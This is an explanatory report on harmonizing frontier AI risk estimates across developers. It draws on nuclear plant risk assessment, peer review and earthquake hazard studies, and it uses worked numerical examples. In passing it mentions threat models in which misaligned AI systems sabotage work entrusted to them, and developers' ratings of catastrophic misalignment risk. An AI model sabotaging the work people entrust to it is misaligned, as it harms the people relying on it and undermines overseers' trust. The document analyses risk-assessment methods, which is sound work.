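# Harmonized methods for estimating frontier AI risk across developers

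## How a risk estimate is built, and why developers' figures cannot be compared

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Since late 2023 these companies have published safety frameworks that explain how they judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the crippling of a power grid, and what they will do if it could. Each company wrote its own framework and chose its own way of assessing risk. Under a harmonized method, they would all use the same scenarios, type of calculation, rules for consulting experts and outside review, so that a regulator or a rival could compare their results. Nuclear engineers, seismologists, climate scientists and bank supervisors have each tried something similar in their own fields.

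Governments have begun to ask for AI risk assessments before anyone has settled how to do them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for risk assessment but leave most of the method open; the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" methods without defining the term. A common method might make results comparable, or it might only give every developer the same assumptions, depending on what goes into an estimate.

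### Attempts, success and harm

Safety engineers usually define risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adopt that definition from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. To get from the definition to a number, an analyst starts with a scenario, a defined path from a starting event to a harm. In one such scenario a criminal group breaks into a company's network, finds its records, encrypts them and demands a ransom. The risk model, meaning the structure of steps and numbers that turns the scenario into an estimate, then has three factors:

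yearly risk = attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The middle factor, the chance of success, is the product of the chances of completing each step. If half of all groups get into the network, 40% of those find the records, and 10% of those finish before the defenders stop them, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2%. Each of these numbers is a parameter. With 200 attempts a year and $5 million of harm per success, the expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $20 million a year. Nuclear engineers developed this method, which they call probabilistic risk assessment.

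If the figures describe a world without the AI model under assessment, the $20 million is the baseline risk. The analyst next asks which parameters the AI model would change. It might draw in more attackers, let each one attack more often, make some step easier or make each success more damaging. Suppose it lifts the last step from 10% to 15%. Success rises from 2% to 3%, expected harm rises to $30 million, and the extra $10 million is the uplift. More generally, if the AI model multiplies attempts by *a*, success by *b* and harm by *c*, the added risk is the baseline × (*abc* − 1). The addition scales with the baseline, so a mistake in the baseline passes into the uplift in full. (The formula is no help where the baseline is close to zero, as it may be for a novice who tries to build a biological weapon. There the analyst has to estimate the risk with the AI model directly.)

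Multiplying a risk model's parameters also assumes that they are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models make this assumption, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Suppose an analyst thinks that each of two steps has either a 10% or a 50% chance of success, with equal odds, for an average of 30%. Multiplying the averages gives 9% for the pair. If one capability drives both steps, so that both chances are 10% or both are 50%, the right average is 13%. This choice alone could make one developer's estimate 44% higher than another's, even with identical evidence.

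### Five things to agree on

To use a common method, developers would have to agree on the scenarios, the structure of the risk model, the parameters and the data behind them, how to elicit expert judgments, and how to report results and let outsiders review them.

A risk estimate includes only the scenarios that someone has modeled. No team can cover everything that a general-purpose AI model might help someone do, and Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may therefore yield only lower bounds. The field also has no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

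An analyst can structure a risk model as a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident through its possible causes; an event tree, which works forwards from a starting event; or a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables that influence one another. Specialists have not agreed on which method suits which AI risk, and if several groups model the same scenario in different ways, their outputs are hard to compare. Shared building blocks would make comparison easier. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take, is a good candidate for cybersecurity, but biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent.

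The parameters must be estimated from data, but the baseline is hard to establish. Sources report very different damage figures, and the usual trackers of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part. As attackers make AI part of their ordinary operations, it is also becoming harder to observe what they would have achieved without it. Where data are missing, experts estimate the parameter, and the result depends on who is on the panel (specialists, professional forecasters, or language models acting as experts) and how their answers are combined. Developers may then publish anything from a full calculation with ranges to a single adjective. Workshop participants complained that even test results lack a standard reporting template.

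The same participants leaned towards keeping several risk models for each question. Agreement between models with different assumptions increases confidence in the result, while disagreement points to the assumption that matters most. Fully harmonizing the models' structure would make estimates easier to compare but would remove this check.

### Two developers, one threshold

A good risk estimate could be reproducible, comparable, or accurate. It is reproducible if different teams analysing the same system get nearly the same number. Two estimates are comparable if a difference between them reflects a difference between the systems and not between the methods. An estimate is accurate if it is close to the true risk. An invented case with two developers shows how these properties differ.

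Developer A assumes the figures above: 200 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $5 million of harm per success, for a baseline of $20 million a year. Its AI model raises the success rate by half, to 3%, which adds $10 million. Developer B assumes 400 attempts, a 4% success rate and the same harm per success, for a baseline of $80 million. Its AI model raises the success rate by a quarter, to 5%, which adds $20 million. B's published figure is twice A's only because B assumes a larger baseline. On A's baseline, B's AI model would add $5 million, half as much as A's.

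Now suppose both developers adopt A's baseline, and a regulator sets a risk threshold of $20 million in added harm, above which a developer must act.

| Case | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | True addition, A | True addition, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate baselines; A's is right | $10m | $20m | $10m | $5m |
| Shared baseline, correct | $10m | $5m | $10m | $5m |
| Shared baseline, ten times too low | $10m | $5m | $100m | $50m |
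| Shared baseline correct, but a path is missing for B | $10m | $5m | $10m | $85m |

If the shared baseline is ten times too low, the ranking of the two AI models does not change, because the error shrinks both additions by the same factor and their ratio is still two to one. But the error can change whether a model passes the threshold, which is a fixed sum of money. Both models pass at $10 million and $5 million when both should fail at $100 million and $50 million. This is correlated error, a mistake that several estimates share because they rest on the same assumption, and comparing the two estimates would not reveal it.

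In the last row, the shared scenarios omit a path by which B's AI model adds a further $80 million. The ranking is then wrong as well, and B's AI model is judged to be under the threshold although its true added risk is four times the threshold. The ranking can also be wrong when no path is omitted. For example, A's AI model might mostly help with ransomware and B's with payment fraud, while the common baseline is right for ransomware but ten times too low for fraud. If the estimates are then $10 million for A and $5 million for B, the true additions are $10 million and $50 million.

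A shared method can make estimates reproducible without making them comparable or accurate. With the missing path, every team that follows the rules gets the same two numbers and ranks the AI models in the same wrong order. With the low baseline, the estimates are reproducible and comparable but not accurate. Estimates can also be comparable without being reproducible. If one laboratory assessed both AI models using the $20 million baseline, it would find $10 million for A's and $5 million for B's. A laboratory using the $80 million baseline would find $40 million and $20 million. The second laboratory's figures are four times the first's, but both find A's AI model twice as harmful as B's. Finally, an estimate can be accurate without being reproducible or comparable. In the first row, A's estimate was right from the start, but a team with B's assumptions would not have reproduced it, and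 it did not help rank the two AI models while B's estimate was wrong. Reproducibility and comparability would follow from accuracy only if every estimate were accurate to within a margin smaller than the gap between the AI models.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement across risk models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy, since two models with very different damage totals can still rank three interventions the same way. That seems right for choosing among interventions, but it does not apply to thresholds. As they acknowledge, setting or enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, which a partial set of scenarios does not supply.

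### Categories without a common unit

Real developers mostly do not publish figures like those of A and B. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July, describes four thresholds in words. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its assessments. An AI model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would not have to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. The other two thresholds concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings (systems that might sabotage the work people entrust to them) and the automation of research.

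OpenAI grades capabilities, including those for cyber attacks, as High or Critical. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyber, so OpenAI's Critical cyber grade has no Anthropic counterpart. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd that Anthropic left cyber out of the core threat models in its August 2026 assessment, though he grants the argument that cyber attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own. If one AI model is at CB-1 and another is at High, a reader cannot tell from those grades which adds more risk.

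Part of the problem is that these are grades of capability. Jackson and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves, and the equation shows why. A CB-1 finding is evidence about the chance that a novice succeeds, but not about the number of novices who would try, which is a separate parameter. Anthropic's policy does include a few numbers, but they measure other things. For example, Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons plausibly traceable to automated research.

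When Anthropic does assess risk, it rates it in words. In June 2026, it described the uplift Claude Sonnet 5 gives to people who could not make weapons on their own as "limited", and added that this was uncertain. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) argued that the model was not more capable overall than the earlier Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Risk Report came close to a risk equation. It wrote the main part of misalignment risk as a sum of terms, each the product of three factors, but graded the factors in words. Readers cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk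 doubled or rose a hundredfold.

In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and it urged the first four to adopt measurable ones. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence up to early June. Three of those companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had no published framework.

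Nuclear engineers can draw on long records of failed components. AI developers have no such history, and the few numbers they give often come from consulting experts. The lack of failure records is a good reason to give wide ranges but a weaker reason to give none, since "low" is also a judgment of likelihood, just without a number.

### Static and dynamic baselines

Numbers alone would not make developers' risk estimates comparable, because developers also use different baselines. The standard account of these baselines is *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. With a static baseline, developers compare every model with what was available at one fixed date, such as 2023. With a dynamic baseline, which the forum also calls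 marginal risk assessment, they ask what a model adds to everything already available when they release it.

The two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI model. If the 2023 baseline is $20 million and each new AI model raises the risk by 10% over the previous level, the eighth adds $3.9 million on the dynamic baseline. That is far below the $20 million threshold, and each of the seven before it was also below. Measured against 2023, however, the eighth brings the total increase to $22.9 million, which exceeds the threshold. The forum calls this "risk creep". A dynamic baseline also makes the result depend on release dates. If two developers release equally capable AI models a month apart, the whole uplift is attributed to the first and almost none to the second.

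The forum objects that a developer who holds to the static baseline may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards, and that the threat from attackers changes for reasons unrelated to AI. The first objection concerns competition and doesn't affect the estimate, but the second is harder to answer because a 2023 baseline becomes a less accurate measure of attackers and defences over time.

In June 2025 the forum's six framework-holders stood as follows.

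| Developer | Point of comparison |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fixed 2023 baseline for the first assessment, before safeguards |
| Microsoft | Tools and information currently available, including AI models that anyone can download |
| Meta | "Net new" outcomes that existing tools and other frontier AI models do not already allow |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a rival has released a similar system without comparable protection |
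| Google | May adjust security levels if widely available AI models have similar capabilities and have caused no demonstrable severe harm |

For OpenAI and Google, the comparison with rivals affects what protection a developer must provide, but not how large the risk is. Anthropic had a similar provision for its safeguards.

Anthropic's 2026 documents use more than one baseline. The definition of CB-2 still refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it, so its baseline is no AI at all. In its Risk Reports, the company commits to stating the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It adds a marginal analysis if it judges the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers' systems already pose.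 If that argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Each comparison suits its purpose, but "uplift" has more than one meaning even within one company. Anthropic also revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, so CB-2 verdicts from before and after that date are based on slightly different criteria.

The forum described the choice of baseline as an open question that would benefit from harmonized practice across the industry. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and which analyses are adequate.

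## Nuclear power: a consensus standard and peer review for plant risk estimates

Anthropic's suggestion that third parties should judge whether a risk analysis is adequate has a working precedent in American nuclear power. Reactor owners estimate the chance of an accident themselves. Engineering societies write the requirements for those estimates, analysts from outside the plant check each study against the requirements, and the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), focuses on the assumptions that matter most to its decisions. This arrangement followed a programme in which every US plant produced a risk study in its own way and the results were hard to compare.

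### From a broken pipe to a core damage frequency

An event tree for a reactor branches into success and failure at each safety system that should respond to the starting event. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, includes one for a small pipe break in a boiling water reactor, which Lochbaum mislabeled a fault tree. After the break, the control rods must stop the chain reaction. If they do, a high-pressure system must pump in water as fast as the pipe loses it. If that system fails, the operators must lower the pressure in the reactor so that low-pressure pumps can take over. If too little water reaches the fuel, it overheats and the core is damaged.

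Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The high-pressure system fails 5% of the time, the operators fail to lower the pressure 1% of the time, and the two low-pressure systems both fail 0.09% of the time. The example leaves out the cooling that the core needs over the following days. Under these assumptions, two paths end in core damage.

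| Path after the break | Calculation | Core damage events per 10 million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure system fails; operators do not lower the pressure | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.01 | 5 |
| High-pressure system fails; operators lower the pressure; both low-pressure systems fail | 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.0009 | 0.45 |

The system failure rates come from fault trees. The high-pressure system might fail because the pump does not start (2%), because it is out for maintenance (1%), because a valve sticks (1%) or because its battery is dead (1%). Any one of these is enough to disable the system, so the analyst adds the probabilities and gets 5%. (The exact figure is 4.9%, since two causes can occur together.) The analyst multiplies the probabilities when a failure requires two things to go wrong. If each low-pressure system fails 3% of the time, both fail 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of the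 time.

That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If both need the same cooling water, and the cooling water fails 0.2% of the time, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.29%. The estimate for the second path then rises from 0.45 to 1.4. Engineers call cooling water, electricity, ventilation and compressed air support systems, and much of a plant's risk depends on which safety systems share them.

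The analyst repeats the exercise for other starting events, such as large pipe breaks, power cuts and floods, then adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. Lochbaum gives the example of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. A study that stops there is a Level 1 probabilistic risk assessment. In Level 2, analysts assess whether the containment building would hold in the radioactive material, and in Level 3 they estimate what a release would do to people nearby.

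Most owners submitted only Levels 1 and 2, which omit consequences, and Lochbaum objected that these were therefore not risk assessments. The missing term in the previous section's equation is the harm per success. Two plants with the same core damage frequency pose different risks if only one is near a city. But every owner at least reported the same quantity in the same unit, which AI developers do not do.

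### The Individual Plant Examinations

In November 1988 the NRC asked every owner to examine its plant for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The NRC (1996) listed four aims for these Individual Plant Examinations. Owners were to learn how severe accidents develop, find the most likely sequences at their own plant, get a more quantitative idea of the probabilities, and reduce them if necessary. Owners could do all of this without using the same methods as one another. The NRC did not require probabilistic risk assessment, though every owner chose it. The NRC received 75 studies covering 108 reactors and summarized the lessons in NUREG-1560, published as a draft in November 1996 and in final form in December 1997.

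Camp, Dingman and colleagues, from the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories and a contractor, helped review the studies and explained the spread in the results in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. They report that results for most boiling water reactors fell within a tenfold range, with a few outliers. Among pressurized water reactors, the other main US type, results generally varied more within each family of similar plants than between families. The reviewers attribute the spread to real differences in design, modelling assumptions and the data analysts used, but do not say how much each contributed. They think much of it reflects real differences in support systems, such as the number of backup generators or how long the batteries last.

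Some modelling differences were still large. If the control rods fail in a boiling water reactor, operators are supposed to stop the automatic system that lowers the pressure. Some owners assumed that core damage follows if operators forget, others assumed that it follows only if something else also fails, and others left the action out. The modelled time that operators had to start injecting boron, the backup way of stopping the reaction, ranged from one to 45 minutes. Some owners of older plants ignored leaks from pump seals that would have disabled the cooling system their estimates relied on.

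Estimates of human error varied most visibly. About 80% of the boiling water studies listed lowering the pressure by hand, the operators' task in the example, among the most important human actions. Analysts' estimates of the probability of failure at this task differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100, even leaving out the extremes. If one team in the example used 1% and another used 0.01%, the first path would fall from 5 to 0.05 and the total from 5.45 to 0.5. Their results for this pipe break would differ elevenfold even if they agreed on everything else.

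Camp and colleagues found reasonable explanations for much of this variation too. Cooper, a plant in Nebraska, had a relatively low value for a sequence in which the operators had up to four hours to act. They could see no clear reason for other low values, and the lowest, from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, resulted from the method its analysts had used for human error throughout. They also warn that "consistency does not necessarily imply validity," which applies to any shared method. An owner who assumes that the plant is average and adjusts only for the time available may well get a number close to everyone else's, even though a proper examination of that plant might have given a much higher or lower one.

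Comparing plants of the same design gives a rough indication of how much risk estimates depend on the method rather than the plant. Lochbaum compared Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri, which were built to the same standard Westinghouse design. According to their owners' studies, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee share a design and an owner. The first calculations made an accident about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah, but after some recalculation it was twice as likely. Unless the owner made major changes to Watts Bar in between, most of the original gap came from the calculations.

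The comparison is strong for Watts Bar and weaker elsewhere. Twin plants can differ in procedures, maintenance and later modifications, especially under different owners. Lochbaum also counts it as a failure that the estimated accident risk for Indian Point 3 in New York was more than 25% higher than for Indian Point 2, but a gap of that size is close agreement for quantities that commonly vary tenfold.

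Engineers explained the spread in different ways. Kukielka and Jebsen (1997), in *Comments on NUREG-1560, Vol.1, Draft*, wanted the NRC to stress that it was surveying the results of a young discipline whose practitioners disagreed. They also thought real differences between plants contributed. The NRC's advisers later emphasized the owners' different analytical tools. The programme's results could not separate the effect of the plant from that of the team, because both changed from one study to the next. Isolating the team's effect requires several teams to analyse the same plant, as in the intercomparison exercises described later.

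The studies were also uneven in quality. The NRC staff judged some owners' assumptions unacceptable and asked for better analyses. The draft second volume of the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program* included a chapter on the attributes of a good probabilistic risk assessment, with headings such as starting events, accident sequences, systems, data and human reliability. A similar standard was already in preparation.

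### Criteria without prescribed methods

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the standard, and in March 1999 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of independent experts that advises the NRC, reviewed a draft. In *Proposed ASME Standard for Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1999), the committee warned that a very prescriptive standard would hold back better models. It also warned that a standard listing every method in use would make them all look equally credible, which experience had shown they were not. The committee thought ASME had struck the right balance by setting out what an acceptable study must achieve and referring to particular methods only where experts broadly agreed on them. It wanted ASME to state plainly in the text that the emphasis was on criteria.

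The committee also pointed out that this freedom lets two owners satisfy the same criterion with different methods, so meeting the requirements "does not guarantee" a study of acceptable quality. The standard therefore had to include peer review, and the committee suggested that reviewers take part during the work instead of only judging it at the end.

Unlike the rest of the draft, the part on expert judgment favoured one approach, and the committee asked ASME to bring it into line. The draft also had no requirements for combining the judgments of several experts, a step the committee called crucial and one that was already contentious in the study of earthquake hazard. The committee warned that the average unavailability of a system with two redundant trains of equipment is not the product of the trains' average unavailabilities, because averaging over time makes them dependent. Multiplying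 the average chances of two attack steps that depend on one AI capability is the same kind of error.

ASME issued the standard in 2002 to cover accidents that begin inside the plant while the reactor is running at power. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) published companion standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires in 2007, and the two societies combined all three in 2008. Revisions followed in 2009 and 2013, and a substantial rewrite in 2022. The foreword to ASME's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) describes the current edition as a light edit of the 2022 text. The standard covers core damage and one part of Level 2, the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

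The standard's requirements form a hierarchy, which *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) explains using the chapter on fires. The chapter has ten technical elements, such as choosing and analysing fire scenarios. Each element has a handful of high-level requirements, and each of these has supporting requirements, the individual points that an analyst must satisfy and a reviewer can check. The fire chapter has 139 supporting requirements. The review describes the standard as the "what-to-do", with the "how-to-do" in separate guidance.

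Capability categories let a requirement be stricter or looser depending on how the study will be used. Roughly, Category I allows generic data and simplifications, while Category II requires realism and detail about the largest contributors to risk. According to Jung and colleagues, Category II is enough for most uses, and Category I is enough for some requirements in some applications. A third, more demanding category existed until 2022, when the joint committee removed it, reasoning that Category II already required refined analysis where it mattered and that a minimum standard need not go further. A study can therefore be adequate for one decision but not for another.

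The 2022 edition has many more supporting requirements overall, but the number for fires fell from 169 to 139. For example, the drafters replaced nine requirements on selecting electrical cables with one, condensing much of the old detail into the phrase "by using a structured and systematic process". Reviewers need more judgment to decide whether an owner has met the new requirement than to check nine specific points. However, the drafters made the documentation requirements more detailed and, for nearly every element of the fire analysis, explicitly required that uncertainties in the models be identified and recorded.

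The standard does set numerical limits on what an analyst may leave out. An analyst may drop a minor contributor if it makes up less than 1% of the total, or if it adds less than one core damage event in 100 million reactor-years and less than one large early release in a billion. In either case, the dropped contributors together must not exceed 5% of the group that the analyst is screening. This rule keeps teams from pruning their models at different points. But it applies only to contributors already listed, so it cannot reveal a missing accident path like the one that reversed the ranking of developers A and B.

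### Peer review and the regulator's share

Reviewers from outside the plant's own team record which capability category the study reaches on each requirement. Where the study falls short, they write a finding. The owner must correct the model or answer the objection, and independent reviewers check the result before the finding is closed. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, publishes the procedure, including the steps for closing findings. Analysts must also classify each later change to the model as routine maintenance or an upgrade, because an upgrade, such as a switch to a new method, needs a new peer review. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, an association of utilities with that type of reactor, provides these definitions and the rules for reviewing newly developed methods.

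The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 combines these pieces. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, an acceptable study meets the staff's technical positions, follows an NRC-endorsed standard, and has passed a peer review under an NRC-endorsed procedure. The staff can then examine the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns without redoing the study. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a staff draft of the guide's next revision, still allows a deeper review for unusual requests and novel methods. How much of a study has to be acceptable depends on the request. Part of the model may be enough if an owner wants permission to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer, but sorting all of a plant's components by their importance to safety may require the complete model.

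The NRC can endorse the standard without accepting every part of it. For each requirement, the staff either have no objection or take an exception, explain the problem and propose a resolution. In one dispute over earthquakes, the industry wanted the guide to accept seismic margin assessment, a simpler method that the standard allowed for some purposes. According to the NRC's *Staff Response to Public Comments on DG-1200*, the staff replied that a seismic margin was not a seismic risk assessment and refused to accept the method as part of a plant's basic study. The 2022 edition of the standard no longer contains it.

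Following the guide is voluntary, and an owner may use another method if it provides a sufficient basis for the NRC's decision. In the same round of comments, industry bodies pointed out that plants under the older licensing rules had no legal duty to keep a probabilistic risk assessment. Owners invest in one because a good study can get them longer allowed repair times or fewer required tests. Holders of the newer combined licences must keep one and upgrade it every four years to cover whatever the NRC has endorsed.

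Endorsement can also lag years behind the standard. In March 2025 the NRC still based its guide on the 2009 edition of the main standard and planned to endorse the 2022 edition in a later revision. An assessment that meets the newest edition follows slightly different rules from one that meets the endorsed edition.

The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light-Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2022) extends the approach to reactors that do not use ordinary water for cooling, such as molten salt designs. It is a guide for trial use, to be revised with experience, and it endorses a standard that covers every stage from the starting event to the radiation people would receive. The NRC checks the results against a staff position for each technical element. These reactors are the nearest nuclear equivalent to a frontier AI model in one respect, because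 they have little operating history from which to estimate failure rates.

### What the standard changed

The standard and peer review clearly improved procedure. A reviewer can name the requirement a study fails, the owner can respond to that point, and the regulator does not have to start each review from scratch. It is harder to tell whether the estimates became more comparable. The NRC says it aims for confidence in the technical content and more consistent reviews, but it gives no before-and-after figure for the gap between sister plants such as Wolf Creek and Callaway. The shrinking gap at Watts Bar shows how much revised calculations can matter, but it came before the standard.

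The NRC can check plant owners' estimates against its own Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, which its staff use to judge how serious an inspection finding or an actual event was. The staff build these models on a common pattern for the plants they regulate, so the models can help separate differences in method from differences between plants. Suppose the owners of two sister plants report two and four core damage events per 100,000 reactor-years, while the SPAR models give three for both. The NRC would then have reason to suspect the owners' methods first. If the SPAR models also gave the second plant twice the frequency of the first, the plants themselves would more likely differ, unless both sets of models relied on the same faulty information about one of them.

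A SPAR model provides a second estimate of a plant's risk, which can also be wrong. When the NRC was revising Regulatory Guide 1.200 before 2009, industry bodies warned that neither the owners' studies nor the SPAR models would meet the guide's expectations for many years. These bodies had an interest in saying so, because they wanted the guide confined to voluntary applications. Still, their warning is a reason not to treat agreement between a SPAR model and an owner's study as proof that either is correct.

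Choosing criteria over methods also left some of the old variation in place. When the NRC piloted the guide, its staff found that analysts needed more guidance on method in several areas, including how to identify the key assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate the frequency of accidents that begin with a failed support system, account for the physical effects of events such as a burst steam line, and treat reactors that share a site. Support systems were already a major source of differences between the plant examinations. If owners identify their key assumptions in different ways, the staff's review of those assumptions will also vary.

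Fire analysis had the opposite problem. Industry bodies complained that the standard in effect required a single method, which the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute had published in 2005 as NUREG/CR-6850. They wanted a trial period of perhaps three to five years because early users were already trying to modify the method. The NRC staff declined, saying that they endorsed the standard's technical adequacy and that its level of detail was up to the standards bodies. In 2024 Jung and colleagues still listed chapters of NUREG/CR-6850 as guidance for all ten elements of the fire analysis, most of them with later supplements.

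When plants use a common method to estimate fire risk, a difference between two plants' estimates is more likely to be real. But if the method overstates how often cabinets catch fire, it does so at every plant, and a reviewer who checks an owner's work against the standard will not find this correlated error. The industry told the NRC that analysts were increasingly using conservative assumptions, which tend to overstate risk, and that adding such results together could distort the picture of where the danger lay. The staff agreed and revised the guide. Conservative assumptions can also distort comparisons, since a plant whose owner modelled fire risk carefully may look safer than an equally safe plant whose owner used the default values.

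### Conformity and truth

Critics can fairly say that peer review shows that a risk estimate follows the standard, not that it is correct. Before the standard existed, Lochbaum made the underlying complaint that plant studies relied on optimistic assumptions. They assumed that plants always met their safety requirements, although owners reported more than a thousand violations a year, and that plants were soundly designed, although owners reported hundreds of design problems a year. They also assumed that the reactor vessel could not fail. If every study makes the same optimistic assumption and reviewers permit it, every study can pass review with an estimate that is too low. The industry drew a similar distinction for its own reasons when it told the NRC that an analysis could be "of high 'quality'" and still be technically inadequate.

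Nobody can check a core damage frequency directly. If the true rate were one in 20,000 reactor-years, 108 reactors would have an accident about every 185 years, and the probability of 20 years without one would be about 90%. If the rate were ten times higher, that probability would still be about 34%. Twenty years without an accident is therefore weak evidence that an estimate is right to within a factor of ten. Analysts can test parts of the estimate, such as how often pumps fail to start, and outside reviewers with experience of other plants can assess whether the accident paths and assumptions make sense. For this reason, the advisory committee called robust peer review the best available way to judge quality, though it did not claim that review would produce the right number.

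The second reply is that the NRC's policy since 1995 has been to use probabilistic risk assessment alongside its traditional engineering rules, so a wrong estimate still leaves other protections in place. Industry bodies have also pointed out that most applications depend on the change in risk, not the total. For example, an owner who wants more time to repair a diesel generator has to show that the extra risk is small, and errors in unrelated parts of the study, such as the analysis of pipe breaks, largely cancel out.

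Errors in the related parts of the study carry through to the estimate of added risk. Most of the extra risk from a missing generator arises when the plant loses its outside power supply. If the study puts the frequency of such power cuts at half its true value, it will also put the added risk at about half its true value, just as a mistake in an AI developer's baseline carries through to the estimate of uplift. Lochbaum objected that the NRC was already using such studies to approve fewer tests and inspections, and he wanted it to stop until owners had corrected them. The policy of keeping the engineering rules addresses his objection only as long as the NRC does not use the same estimates to relax those rules.

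## Earthquake hazard at nuclear sites: two rival studies and the procedure that followed

A plant's risk study needs a frequency for every event that could start an accident. Operating records supply some frequencies, such as the rate of small pipe breaks, but strong earthquakes in the eastern United States are so rare that analysts must rely on what seismologists and geologists infer from sparse evidence. In the 1980s two large projects consulted such experts about largely the same reactor sites, and at several sites the projects' average hazard estimates differed by a factor of a hundred or more. The disagreement led to a formal procedure for using expert judgment, and later to a single model of earthquake sources for the whole region.

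### How analysts calculate a hazard curve

A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly chance that the ground at a site will shake harder than each of a range of levels. Engineers often express the shaking in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (NUREG/CR-6372), give the standard calculation, which in words is:

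yearly rate of shaking above level *a* = sum over all sources of (earthquakes per year × share of them that shake the site harder than *a*)

A source is a fault, or an area in which the analyst treats earthquakes as equally likely at every point. The analyst counts only earthquakes large enough to matter to engineers, for example those above magnitude 5. The share of these that shake the site more strongly than level *a* depends on their magnitudes (typically, each extra unit makes earthquakes about ten times rarer) and their distances from the site. The analyst estimates this share with a ground motion model, an equation that predicts shaking from magnitude and distance. Earthquakes of the same size and distance do not all shake a site equally, so the model gives a spread of outcomes, and the analyst calculates the fraction above *a*.

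Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site has one source nearby and a busier one far away.

| Source | Earthquakes per year | Share above 0.2 g | Share above 0.4 g | Events above 0.2 g per million years | Events above 0.4 g per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2% | 200 | 20 |
| Far | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 50 | 5 |
| Total | | | | 250 | 25 |

On the hazard curve, shaking exceeds 0.2 g about once in 4,000 years and 0.4 g about once in 40,000 years. The chance of exceeding 0.2 g over 40 years is about 1%.

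Another expert might draw the sources differently or prefer another ground motion model, and would get a different curve. Budnitz and colleagues call this epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and could be reduced by better data. They distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even with thousands of years of recordings from the site. A full study therefore produces a family of curves, which analysts summarize by taking the mean or median at each level of shaking.

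### Same sites, different means

The NRC paid for the first project, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its method grew out of a questionnaire on eastern earthquakes that ten experts answered for *Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Bernreuter, 1980). The final study, from 1989, covered 69 plant sites. That same year, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, published its own study of most of those sites.

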